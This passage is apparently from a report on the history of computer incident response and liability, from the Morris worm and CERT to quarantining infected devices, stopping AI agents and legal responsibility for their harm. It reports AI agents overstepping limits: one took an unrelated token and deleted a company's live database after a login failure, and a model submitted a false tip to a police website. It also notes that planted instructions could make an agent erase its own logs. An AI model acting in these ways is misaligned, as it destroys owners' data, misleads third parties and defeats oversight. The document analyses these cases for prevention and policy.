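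Eichin and Rochlis, who helped analyse the worm at MIT, describe the response there in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989). At the Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais noticed strange programs running sometime after ten that night and assumed the fault was local. The lab's staff stopped the programs, as an operator would have done, saw that everything looked normal and went out for dinner and ice cream. They realised only afterwards that the programs were arriving by email, and they cut the lab off from the rest of the campus.

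Stopping the worm on one machine no longer worked because a neighbouring machine could send another copy. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center repeatedly cleared their workstations, but the machines reinfected one another. Tim Shepard, a graduate student, reloaded one machine's system software from tape to start from a version he trusted, but a restored machine still had the flaws that had let the worm in. Each site needed a fix for those flaws, and the people working on fixes were scattered across the country.

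| Thursday 3 November, Eastern time | Message | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2:28 am | Peter Yee of NASA warned a mailing list about the worm | Two MIT students tried several times to phone him for more information |
| 3:34 am | Andy Sudduth of Harvard anonymously listed three steps to stop the worm | It reached MIT's Project Athena, a campus computing project, on Saturday morning |
| 5:58 am | Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a repair for a flaw in the mail program | Gene Spafford of Purdue forwarded it about two hours later |
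| About 8 am | Ed Wang of Berkeley emailed a colleague about a second flaw | The colleague read the email after the crisis |
| 10:18 pm | Bostic posted a repair for the second flaw | Most sites were clear of the worm by Friday evening |

Sudduth's message should have been the most useful, because Morris had phoned him. It covered the second flaw almost 19 hours before Bostic's repair did. Eichin and Rochlis say the message was delayed about 26 hours on its way to Project Athena, but the timestamps they print give a delay of 50 hours.

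The sites caused much of this delay themselves. Many shut down email because the worm was using it. The worm had other ways in, so these sites remained exposed and stopped receiving instructions for removing the worm. Other sites that relied on them to relay email lost it too. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected and could work together throughout.

Administrators mostly got help from people they already knew, and even then it was hard to be sure who was calling. When the MIT team phoned Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange analyses, they had trouble persuading the person who answered that they were not the attacker. They offered a number that Berkeley could check in a public directory, but nobody called back.

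On Thursday evening Spafford set up a mailing list called Phage for the people he had been sending information to. *Coordinating Across Chaos* (Chaudhary, 2019) reports that the list's members soon argued about who should be on it. Some worried that somebody would reuse the worm's code to exploit a new flaw. When Spafford asked whether to admit a New York Times reporter, the members said no.

Sites without the right personal contacts did worse. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a GAO investigation for the US Congress, reports that users said they did not know whom to tell. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting repairs and had no Unix expert on site to choose between them. Almost a month later, some sites had still not reconnected their computers.

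### How many computers the worm infected

Most accounts say the worm infected 6,000 computers, a figure that started as a guess. On the Thursday night, two MIT officials told a television crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of MIT's 2,000. Reporters applied that percentage to the whole network. Eichin and Rochlis later called the 10 percent rate "a pure guess".

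A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet estimated that the worm had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines. That may be too low, because an administrator at Stanford reported that it had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on campus, which would mean at least 1,250 at one university. Nobody can determine the true number now, because no organisation was responsible for counting.

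Estimates of the cost are even less certain. The same Harvard researcher put the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. Chaudhary credits GAO with an estimate of $98 million, but GAO's chapter on the damage gives only the Harvard range and the losses at two laboratories, $72,500 and $100,000.

### From personal contacts to response teams

Within weeks DARPA, the Defense Department research agency that had sponsored the network, set up an emergency centre called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh. It was to be a single point of contact that anyone on the Internet could reach at any hour. DARPA announced it on 6 December 1988, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week it had four people working part-time.

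Some of the centre's staff had no background in computer security. They answered the phone, wrote down the problem and passed it to somebody with the right knowledge. By June 1989 the centre could call on more than 100 outside specialists. The centre had no authority over any site and could only make recommendations, so GAO wanted the government agencies that funded the network to form a group to set security policy for all of it.

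In October 1989 another worm, called WANK, attacked a different network that NASA and others used. Several groups analysed it separately, and small errors in their work hid that they were all studying the same program. In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams agreed to coordinate, and in 1992 their alliance became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). When the US government announced FIRST in March 1993, it had 16 teams from the United States and five from Europe.

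Australia's first team began that same month. Intruders had been using three universities in Queensland to attack computers overseas, which threatened the universities' research funding. AusCERT's *Forming an Incident Response Team* (1995) explains that the government refused to pay for a team, so the universities paid for one. Like CERT/CC, it had no power to give orders. It won acceptance by helping sites, and most university computer centres eventually agreed to contribute money.

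### Why trust stayed partly regional

Slayton and Clarke argue that as the field grew, trust between individuals had to become trust in institutions. In 1988, an administrator could judge a fix by who had sent it. This became impractical once dozens of teams needed to exchange confidential details of break-ins with people they had never met.

FIRST therefore made joining a formal process. A current member had to nominate a new team, and two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. By 1998 applicants also had to supply an encryption key so that other teams could read their messages privately and check who had sent them. Under published guidelines, teams were supposed to state whom they served, what they would handle and how to reach them. But publishing an excellent policy did not guarantee that a team would keep what others told it confidential.

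When the Melissa virus spread in March 1999, FIRST took almost four days to collect its members' reports and work out what was happening worldwide, and large parts of the world had no response team it could ask.

European teams had already tried to set up their own coordinating centre, EuroCERT, because Pittsburgh was several time zones away. It closed in September 1999. Some teams found it too "top-down", and teams disagreed about whether it should investigate incidents or just pass on messages. A service called Trusted Introducer replaced part of it in 2000. For a fee, it checked a team's practices and listed the team as accredited, but it left teams to handle incidents. By 2006 it had accredited 48 teams.

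Teams in Asia and the Pacific borrowed the idea of accreditation but charged no fee, since some of their members were from much poorer countries. Their association, founded in 2003, also translated between members' languages during incidents, which the European association did not do. In 2004 Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint exercise, even though nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese sites.

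Some parts of the system did work worldwide, including encrypted messages and public warnings about flaws, but an attempt to automate the exchange of incident reports mostly failed. The common format had so many options that teams had to agree in advance how to fill it in, so they needed to trust each other already. A founder of the European network recalled a half-joking rule that members trusted a team "only so far as we can actually throw their members".

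Slayton and Clarke attribute these regional limits to how the system developed, rather than to maintenance being local by nature. People became friends with colleagues they could easily visit, and regional bodies such as the European Commission paid for the training. The evidence fits this explanation, although language and time zones would have caused difficulties whoever paid.

### Home computers without a team

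Response teams were of little use to most people with a PC at home. Each team served a defined set of sites. AusCERT, for example, wanted each of its sites to nominate a security contact it could phone at any hour. A home PC had only its owner, who might not know that anything was wrong.

There were also far too many PCs for response teams to handle every incident. AusCERT found that one full-time technical worker could comfortably take on one new incident a day. In the 1990s, even well-prepared companies had about one virus incident per 1,000 PCs every three months. At that rate, the more than 50 million American homes with a computer in 2000 would have produced about 550 incidents a day, enough to occupy 550 technical workers. Home PCs were probably infected at a higher rate than company PCs.

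Antivirus companies partly filled the gap by analysing each virus once for all their customers. A customer sent in a suspicious file, specialists worked out how to recognise and remove the virus, and every subscriber's PC received the result. From January 2005, Microsoft also sent Windows users a monthly tool that removed the most common infections. These services replaced much of what a response team did, provided that the owner kept the software working and somebody had already found the virus.

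The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, shows how much a central response could achieve without help from PC owners. It turned millions of Windows PCs into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one attacker can command. Each PC generated a new list of Internet addresses every day and checked them for instructions. The attacker needed to control only one address on the list, so defenders had to block all of them.

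Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage Internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to respond to the Conficker worm. The first versions of the worm generated 250 addresses a day, and a version released in early 2009 generated 50,000. According to SecurityWeek, these fell under 103 national domains, such as .in for India, whose managers were often subject to local laws that made it harder to block the addresses. The *Conficker Summary and Review* by ICANN, which coordinates the address system, lists trust among the reasons the effort worked.

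This collaboration was not open to everybody. Schmidt (2014), in *Secrecy Versus Openness*, compares such groups to open-source software projects, since experts from many organisations contribute without anyone ordering them to. But the groups are much less open, because an attacker who joined could learn which addresses they were about to block. The Phage list had faced the same problem twenty years earlier.

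The Conficker Working Group prevented the worm's author from taking control of the botnet but did not get the infected PCs cleaned. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group considered the first its biggest success and the second its biggest failure. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Conficker Worm Remains Ongoing Threat* (2012) counts about 6.5 million infected machines when the group cut off the botnet and 1.7 million at the end of 2011, roughly two years later. If the two counts are comparable, the number halved about once a year.

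In CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, a researcher said that many of the machines still infected were probably running Windows XP without automatic updates. One Internet provider had contacted the same customer 36 times. Each time, the customer reported cleaning the PC, but the infection came back.

### Quarantine and remote clean-up

Internet providers could reach home users more easily than anyone else. A security company could see that an infected machine was using a certain address, but only the provider knew which customer that was. The provider could email the customer or quarantine them, blocking most of their connection and showing a page that explained the problem.

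In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied 220 customers of a medium-sized internet provider who had devices infected with Mirai, a program that takes over cameras, routers and other household equipment. They randomly assigned some of them to quarantine, an email or no notice. Quarantine led to the removal of 92 percent of infections within 14 days, while email had no measurable effect.

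Quarantine accounts for only part of the 92 percent cleanup rate, because 58 to 74 percent of infections disappeared even among customers who received no notice. Mirai exists only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removes it. Only 5 percent of customers whose devices had been cleaned were infected again within five months, although similar devices in the researchers' laboratory had been reinfected within minutes. The researchers could not explain the difference.

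Email worked better in *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), a study of customers whose servers attackers could misuse to flood other people's connections. Among quarantined customers, 87 percent fixed the problem, compared with 76 percent of those who were emailed and just over half of those who received no notice. These customers ran servers, knowingly or not, and many probably understood the instructions better than the owner of an infected camera would.

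Quarantine can work without being strict. Çetin, Altena and colleagues studied 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers in 2017. Customers could easily release themselves the first two times, and about two-thirds did. Of those, 71 percent had removed the infection during their first quarantine. An interruption seems to get people's attention in a way another email does not, but it also cuts off everyone else in the household.

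Police have sometimes acted on infected computers without going through their owners. In April 2011 a US court allowed the FBI to replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords, and tell infected PCs to stop running the program. The program started again whenever a PC restarted, so the new servers had to keep repeating the command. Ten years later, another court let the FBI delete backdoors that attackers had installed on hundreds of American mail servers. The FBI did this without asking the owners, and it did not fix the flaw that had let the attackers in.

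In August 2023 the FBI and its partners took over Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, and made the machines download a program that uninstalled the malware. Such operations can clean machines whose owners would ignore any warning. But they need a channel into the infected machine, and in all three cases the attackers had already built one.

### Stopping an agent and finding out what it did

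For a local agent that calls a hosted model, a professional staff is available again, but only for part of the work.

| Step | Central machine, 1970s | Agent with a hosted model | Agent with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Operators | The owner, or the provider if the requests look suspicious | The owner |
| Work out what happened | Staff, from the system log | The provider, from text sent to and from the model; the owner, from the machine's log | The owner, from the machine's log |
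| Stop it | Operators | The owner or the provider | The owner |
| Repair the damage | Staff, from tape | The owner, from any backups | The owner, from any backups |
| Warn others | Staff, who know all the users | The provider, which can contact its customers | Nobody in particular |

The provider's log can show that the model issued a request to delete a folder, but only the owner's machine can show for certain whether the harness carried it out. An investigator may need logs from both to reconstruct an incident, and either could be missing. Providers normally delete logs after a time, and some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps none.

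When an AI agent runs on downloaded weights, the computer's owner may have the only log of what it did. If the agent has permission to change that log, a planted instruction could make it erase the evidence of an attack. A simple protection is to copy every entry to another machine that the agent cannot write to, though few home users are likely to set this up.

Hosted models are much easier to stop. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It listed this system among the controls on its own most advanced models, so cutting off a customer's agent may take more or less time. A provider can also revoke the key that lets a harness use the model, which stops every copy of the harness using that key.

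Neither measure undoes what the agent has already done or necessarily stops what it is doing. If the model has told the harness to delete 10,000 files, the deletion runs on the owner's computer and can continue after the model stops responding. An intruder who has copied the owner's email password can keep using it until the owner changes it. The owner or the intruder can also connect the harness to another company's model or to downloaded weights.

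Nobody outside can switch off an agent running on downloaded weights, so the owner has to stop the harness or turn off the computer. A remote control helps only if it works independently of the agent. Messages asking the agent to stop, like the ones Summer Yue sent from her phone, are text input that the model itself has to act on.

Internet providers could probably do less about compromised agents than about Mirai. A provider can recognise a camera infected with Mirai because it probes thousands of addresses. An agent that forwards its owner's letters to a thief may use the same encrypted email service it uses for ordinary work, which would make the theft hard for a provider to spot. Quarantine suits control panels exposed to the Internet better. They are misconfigured servers, like those in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, and the cloud companies that host many of them know who rents each machine.

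The company that provides the model could also use a form of quarantine, by pausing an agent's access and showing the owner an explanation before letting it continue. The experiments with Internet customers suggest that this would work better than emailing the owner. False alarms would be harmful, however, if they stopped an agent halfway through paying someone's bills.

### When the central staff miss something

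Even with logs and a halt button, a problem can go unnoticed. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The company disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on several real websites, and it suspended live Internet access for its internal evaluations.

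The false tip was harder to spot than the Morris worm, which people noticed because it slowed computers down. Filling in one web form takes almost no computing power and looks like normal work for a browsing agent. The police noticed nothing important either, because their system had marked the tip as spam. The owner of a local agent would be even less likely to find such behaviour than Anthropic, which employs specialists to watch for it.

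### Attacks in autumn 2026

National agencies began reporting far more AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

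Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble*. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month. At the October pace, the month's total would be about 1,600, at least eight times as many. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure is a count of reports rather than AI attacks, and one break-in at a company that stores data for others can lead to many reports.

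The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning is fairly good evidence that organisations were under heavier attack, but it is much weaker evidence about home computers, whose owners seldom report breaches.

The two sources of AI that the British agency identified require different responses. If an attacker buys resold access to a provider's model, the provider can close the account once it discovers the resale, and can search its logs for what the attacker did. If the attacker runs an open model, defenders have to detect the attack in the systems it targets, as they would with any other intrusion.

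### Who collects AI incidents and flaws

Several bodies now gather reports about AI, but they were set up for different purposes and see different parts of the problem.

| Body | What it collects | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group | Harm, or near harm, involving AI | Public submissions, mostly based on news reports |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor, run by an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | Incidents and hazards involving AI | Automated searches of the news |
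| MITRE's AI incident-sharing programme | Attacks on organisations' AI systems | Organisations, which can remain anonymous |
| The AI security response team at the Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC | Flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | Researchers and developers |
| The CVE programme, which gives software flaws their official numbers | Flaws in software, including harnesses | Researchers and software makers |
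| California's Office of Emergency Services | The most serious safety incidents | Large AI developers, which the law requires to report them, and the public |

The news-based collections are easy to consult but contain only what somebody has made public. They could not have included the false police tip until Anthropic disclosed it. They also cannot show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents are running or what share of incidents reaches a journalist. The 1988 estimates had the same weakness.

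The existing system for reporting software flaws handles flaws in a harness fairly well. The finder tells the developers, they publish a repair and the flaw gets an identifying number. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to report. A planted instruction that works on one company's model may also work on several others, and the person who discovers it may have to contact each company separately under different rules. In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for such flaws and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer affected.

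## Who is held responsible for the harm

After an attack or an accident, people want to know who did it, who could have prevented it and who will pay. On a time-sharing system, they could usually find out quickly. They could use the log to trace the action to a named user, and the staff were the ones who could have set stricter permissions. Users and staff often worked for the same organisation, which bore the loss and could discipline whoever was at fault.

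Personal computers made it much harder to decide who was responsible for harm. A virus arrived on a disk that had passed through many hands, usually with no sign of who had written the virus. The owner of an infected PC had helped to spread the virus but was also its victim. The software's maker might have been able to prevent the infection, but it owed customers almost nothing under its licence. In its licence for Windows XP, Microsoft promised that the product would work substantially as described for 90 days, and generally limited compensation to what the customer had paid or five dollars, whichever was more.

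American courts usually enforced licence terms that limited a software maker's liability. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington state ruled against Mortenson, a construction company whose bid was $1.95 million too low because of a fault in its bidding software. The software's maker, Timberline, had known about the fault and had given some customers a corrected version, but the court held that the licence limited Mortenson's damages to the price of the software. People harmed by somebody else's infected PC had not agreed to any licence, but American courts seldom let anyone recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness.

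### Morris and the author of ILOVEYOU

Robert Morris released his worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. He was identified through a friend's mistake rather than computer logs. The friend phoned the New York Times anonymously but accidentally mentioned the initials "rtm", which a reporter looked up in an online directory.

In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The law punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and caused losses of at least $1,000. Morris appealed, arguing that prosecutors also had to prove he intended the losses. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) describes how he had tried to avoid causing them. His worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked it by making their machines falsely report that they did, so he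 programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would check each computer.

The court ruled that only the access had to be intentional, so Morris was guilty even though he had not meant to cause damage. His sentence of three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine was lighter than the federal guidelines suggested. The fine was less than a fifth of what the worst-hit site had spent dealing with the worm, and none of it went to the victims.

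Investigators found the likely author of ILOVEYOU, also known as the Love Bug, within days of its release on 4 May 2000. According to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*, Internet providers traced the virus to a phone line in Onel de Guzman's apartment in the Philippines. His college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that, like the virus, would steal Internet passwords.

But the Philippines had no law against computer crime. *Philippines / Cyber Law* (Cutler, 2000) reports that a bill had been before its Congress for four years. The president signed it that June, too late to apply to an act committed in May. Investigators tried to use a 1998 law on the misuse of credit cards and passwords instead, but the justice department decided that it did not cover hacking, and prosecutors dropped all the charges in August. De Guzman said at the time that he might have released the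 virus by accident, and NoypiGeeks reports that he admitted creating it in a BBC interview 20 years later.

CBS put the damage at up to $10 billion. Such estimates are very rough, but a former student could not have paid even a small fraction of that sum. No court has convicted anyone of writing Code Red, Slammer or Conficker either. Punishing malware writers may have deterred some people, but it did not compensate victims, so researchers began to look more closely at who could have prevented the harm.

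### Why those who could prevent harm often didn't

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Anderson, who is not related to the author of the 1972 Air Force study, expected problems wherever the party able to protect a system was not the one who would suffer if it failed.

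His main example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The comparison covers only four countries, whose banks surely differed in other ways, but without the difference in the burden of proof it is hard to explain why the banks that spent more had more fraud.

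The same problem affected PC owners. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using their PC against Amazon or Microsoft.

Suppose an owner can buy protection for $10. Without it, the owner will lose $5 and the infected PC will do $50 of harm to other people.

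| | Owner bears only the personal loss | Owner also pays for harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Price of protection | $10 | $10 |
| Cost to the owner of going without | $5 | $55 |
| What a sensible owner does | Goes without | Buys protection |
| Total cost to everyone | $55 | $10 |

The owner in the first column saves $5 and leaves society $45 worse off. Making owners pay for the harm to others only some of the time would be enough to change this. If p is the chance that an owner has to pay, protection is worth buying when 5 + 50p is more than 10, or when p is above 10 percent. For PC owners, p was close to zero, because a company under attack from thousands of PCs could not realistically identify and sue their owners.

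Charging the owner may not be the cheapest solution. If the maker of the operating system could build in the same protection for $1 a copy, it would make more sense to charge the maker. In their 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore give the general rule that whoever can best manage a risk should be liable for it. They found that software companies had instead passed most of the risk on to their customers. Varian proposed holding network operators liable for attacks that came from their networks, because they could put pressure on their users or include protection in the subscription.

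Customers could have rewarded secure software by paying more for it, but most could not tell which software was secure. Anderson and Moore compare this to a market with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer at most about $1,500. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so soon only the bad ones are for sale. A company trying to establish an operating system also had to attract developers, who disliked restrictions on what their programs could do. It was rational for the company to release its product early and fix the security later.

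This account is persuasive about the 1990s, but it does not explain why Microsoft stopped work on Windows in 2002 to look for flaws, even though no law had made the company pay for the damage from Code Red. Large customers could threaten to buy something else, and that seems to have been enough. Home users had much less influence but benefited from the same repairs.

### The case against software liability

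Software companies had reasonable arguments against paying for all the harm caused by flaws in their programs. Every large program has flaws, and criminals do most of the damage. The amount of damage also depends on how customers use the program and whether they install patches. A company that fears lawsuits may also become more secretive about its mistakes.

Insurance might not solve the problem, because one flaw can affect all customers at once. If a million PCs each have an independent 1 percent chance of a $100 loss in a year, an insurer can expect to pay about $1 million every year. If all million PCs suffer the loss together once in a century, the average is the same, but the insurer must pay $100 million in a single year. Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law transferred such risks to it.

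The case against making developers pay for harm caused by flaws in their code is strongest for volunteers who give their code away. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of perhaps half a million web servers. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. If a court had made its developers pay even $10 per server, they would have owed $5 million. The victims would have received almost nothing, and other volunteers would have had good reason to stop publishing their code.

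Companies that sold products containing OpenSSL were much better able to pay for the harm than the volunteers who maintained it. The companies had chosen the code, made money from it and could have tested it. Making sellers responsible for the free components they use protects customers without bankrupting volunteers, and it gives sellers a reason to help maintain those components.

The right approach is less obvious for free software that ordinary people install directly, such as OpenClaw, because there is no seller. OpenClaw's licence, like most free-software licences, disclaims all warranties. Its developers can still prevent a lot of harm with little effort, for instance by turning the sandbox on by default. Holding them liable seems too harsh a way to encourage that, but relying on goodwill leaves owners with no remedy if the developers choose badly.

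### One deleted database

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, in late April 2026. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool that normally runs on the programmer's own computer, and it used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, where programmers test changes away from the live system, when it hit a login problem. It found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. That volume held the live database, and the backups were stored close by.

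Nobody involved wanted this to happen, but several parties could have made it less likely or less harmful.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the agent's owner | That a powerful token was in a file the agent could read | Moved the token, and kept a backup with another provider |
| Cursor, the maker of the harness | That agents sometimes work around obstacles | Required a person's approval before any deletion |
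| The author of a skill, if the agent had used one | How its instructions dealt with failed logins | Told the agent to stop and ask |
| Anthropic, the model's developer | How often the model exceeded its instructions in tests | Trained it to stop more reliably |
| The company hosting the model | What the model had read and which command it issued | Blocked commands that looked destructive |
| The cloud provider | That the volume was in use | Given tokens narrower powers, or kept deleted volumes for a few days |

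No single party had all the relevant information. Anthropic could measure the model's habits but did not know about the token. The cloud provider could see a valid token and a request to delete a volume, but could not tell that the request was a mistake. A delay before permanent deletion would probably have been the best protection for the money, because it guards against mistakes by people as well as agents. A separate backup would also have been cheap, and PocketOS had the strongest reason to make one.

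If a skill had told the agent to look for another token whenever a login failed, the skill's author would deserve much of the blame but might be known only by a GitHub username. If the agent had run on downloaded weights, no outside host could have blocked the command, and the developer could not have recalled the model after learning of the fault.

### What European law changes

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes some of these parties pay without proof that they were careless. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems, whether they run on the customer's computer or a provider's. A victim still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can ease that burden when the technology is so complex that proof is too difficult.

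A directive takes effect through each country's own laws, and some countries are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put its bill to parliament. Januschewsky also notes that a company can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, for as long as it controls the software. PC owners in 1990, by contrast, had no claim if the maker never sent a correction.

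Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that they don't use for work, but not for purely financial losses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). A family may be able to claim the cost of recovering photographs that a defective agent deleted, but not savings that it sent to a thief. PocketOS could not claim for its losses either, because only individuals can.

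Free software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, an arrangement that would have suited OpenSSL. So someone who downloads OpenClaw from a volunteer project probably has no claim against the volunteers, but someone who buys a small computer with OpenClaw preinstalled may have one against the seller. Courts will have to decide whether giving away a model's weights counts as commercial activity when the company also sells access to the model.

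Anyone who substantially alters a product and then puts it on the market becomes responsible as its maker. This could apply to a business that sells a fine-tuned version of a downloaded model. A hobbyist who alters the weights for private use is not supplying a product, and would be liable only under other laws, such as negligence law.

An attacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim, so a company cannot escape liability just by showing that a criminal planted the instruction its agent obeyed. The company may argue that no one knows how to make a model that always resists such instructions, which raises the question of how much safety the public is entitled to expect. The directive lets makers defend themselves by proving that science could not have discovered the defect at the time, though countries may remove this defence. The defence is unlikely to cover prompt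 injection, because the industry already knows about the defect and is struggling to fix it.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, regulators fine companies for selling insecure products, but victims receive no compensation. The Act's timetable required makers to start reporting flaws that attackers were exploiting on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main requirements apply, makers must provide security updates for at least five years unless people are likely to stop using the product sooner. Where appropriate, those updates must install automatically unless the owner opts out. Microsoft voluntarily made much the same change to Windows XP in 2004.

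This Act also exempts unpaid volunteers. It creates a category of open-source "stewards", such as foundations that support free software for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but face no fines. A foundation that supports a popular harness could count as a steward.

In 2025, the European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, another planned EU law, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of deciding which company in the chain is responsible. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

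### Whom the American state laws reach

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but none was designed for people who run models at home. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A good graphics card performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a hobbyist with one would need more than 30,000 years to reach the threshold.

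Even the best open-weight models may fall below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so reaching the threshold would take about 160 trillion tokens. Developers of large open-weight models in 2025 typically reported between 15 and 40 trillion. This calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which could add many more operations, so it does not settle whether the law covers Kimi.

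New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with revenue over $500 million and requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

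Someone who downloads weights, removes the model's refusals and connects it to a harness therefore has no duties under these three laws, though ordinary laws against hacking and fraud still apply. The state laws may reduce harm by making large developers more careful, but they cover safety plans and reports and do little for a person who has already lost money.

### Court decisions so far

Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems tell the public. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two local publishers to scams (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check its sources, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Two years earlier, Air Canada lost a Canadian case in which it argued that it didn't have to honour a discount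 promised by its chatbot because the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders conclude in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise a company could replace its employees with AI and escape responsibility for mistakes. The argument is convincing for airlines and search engine companies, which choose their systems, can test them and profit from them. It is less convincing for someone at home, who also deploys an agent but can hardly inspect the model behind it.

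Few court decisions concern what AI agents have done rather than what they have said. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, to keep its shopping agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. The judge thought Amazon would probably succeed in showing that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The order was preliminary, and an appeals court soon put it on hold. In June, CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) still described the general question of liability to consumers as wide open.

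Companies can partly settle who is responsible by contract while they wait for the courts. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by AI agents. If other banks do the same, they will have less reason to detect an agent's unusual payments, as British banks did when they could blame customers for cash-machine fraud.

### Identifying an agent's owner

An agent that uses its owner's password looks just like its owner to a website. If it uses a rented server and a new account, the website's operator may not know who owns it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, which could be used to look up information such as who is responsible for that copy and what incidents it has been involved in.

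In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues described a way to do this by extending the systems people already use to log in to one website with an account from another:

1. The owner logs in with a company that can vouch for the owner's identity.
2. The agent gets its own digital credential, along with a signed statement of what the owner has authorised it to do.
3. The agent presents both to a website, which checks the signatures and the limits before allowing an action.
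4. If something goes wrong, the website's records connect the action to the agent, and the company that vouched for the owner can say who that was.

A car's number plate works similarly, because a passer-by can note the number but only the authorities can look up the owner. As with number plates, criminals can steal a credential or do without one, and anyone running an open-source harness can remove the part that presents it. Websites could turn away agents without identifiers, but some owners would then disguise their agents as people. Identifiers could also let companies track an honest owner's agent from site to site.

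Identifiers would therefore be most useful against carelessness. In the earlier example, owners had reason to buy protection once the chance of having to pay rose above 10 percent. A scheme that traced even a quarter of harmful agents would raise the chance above that level.

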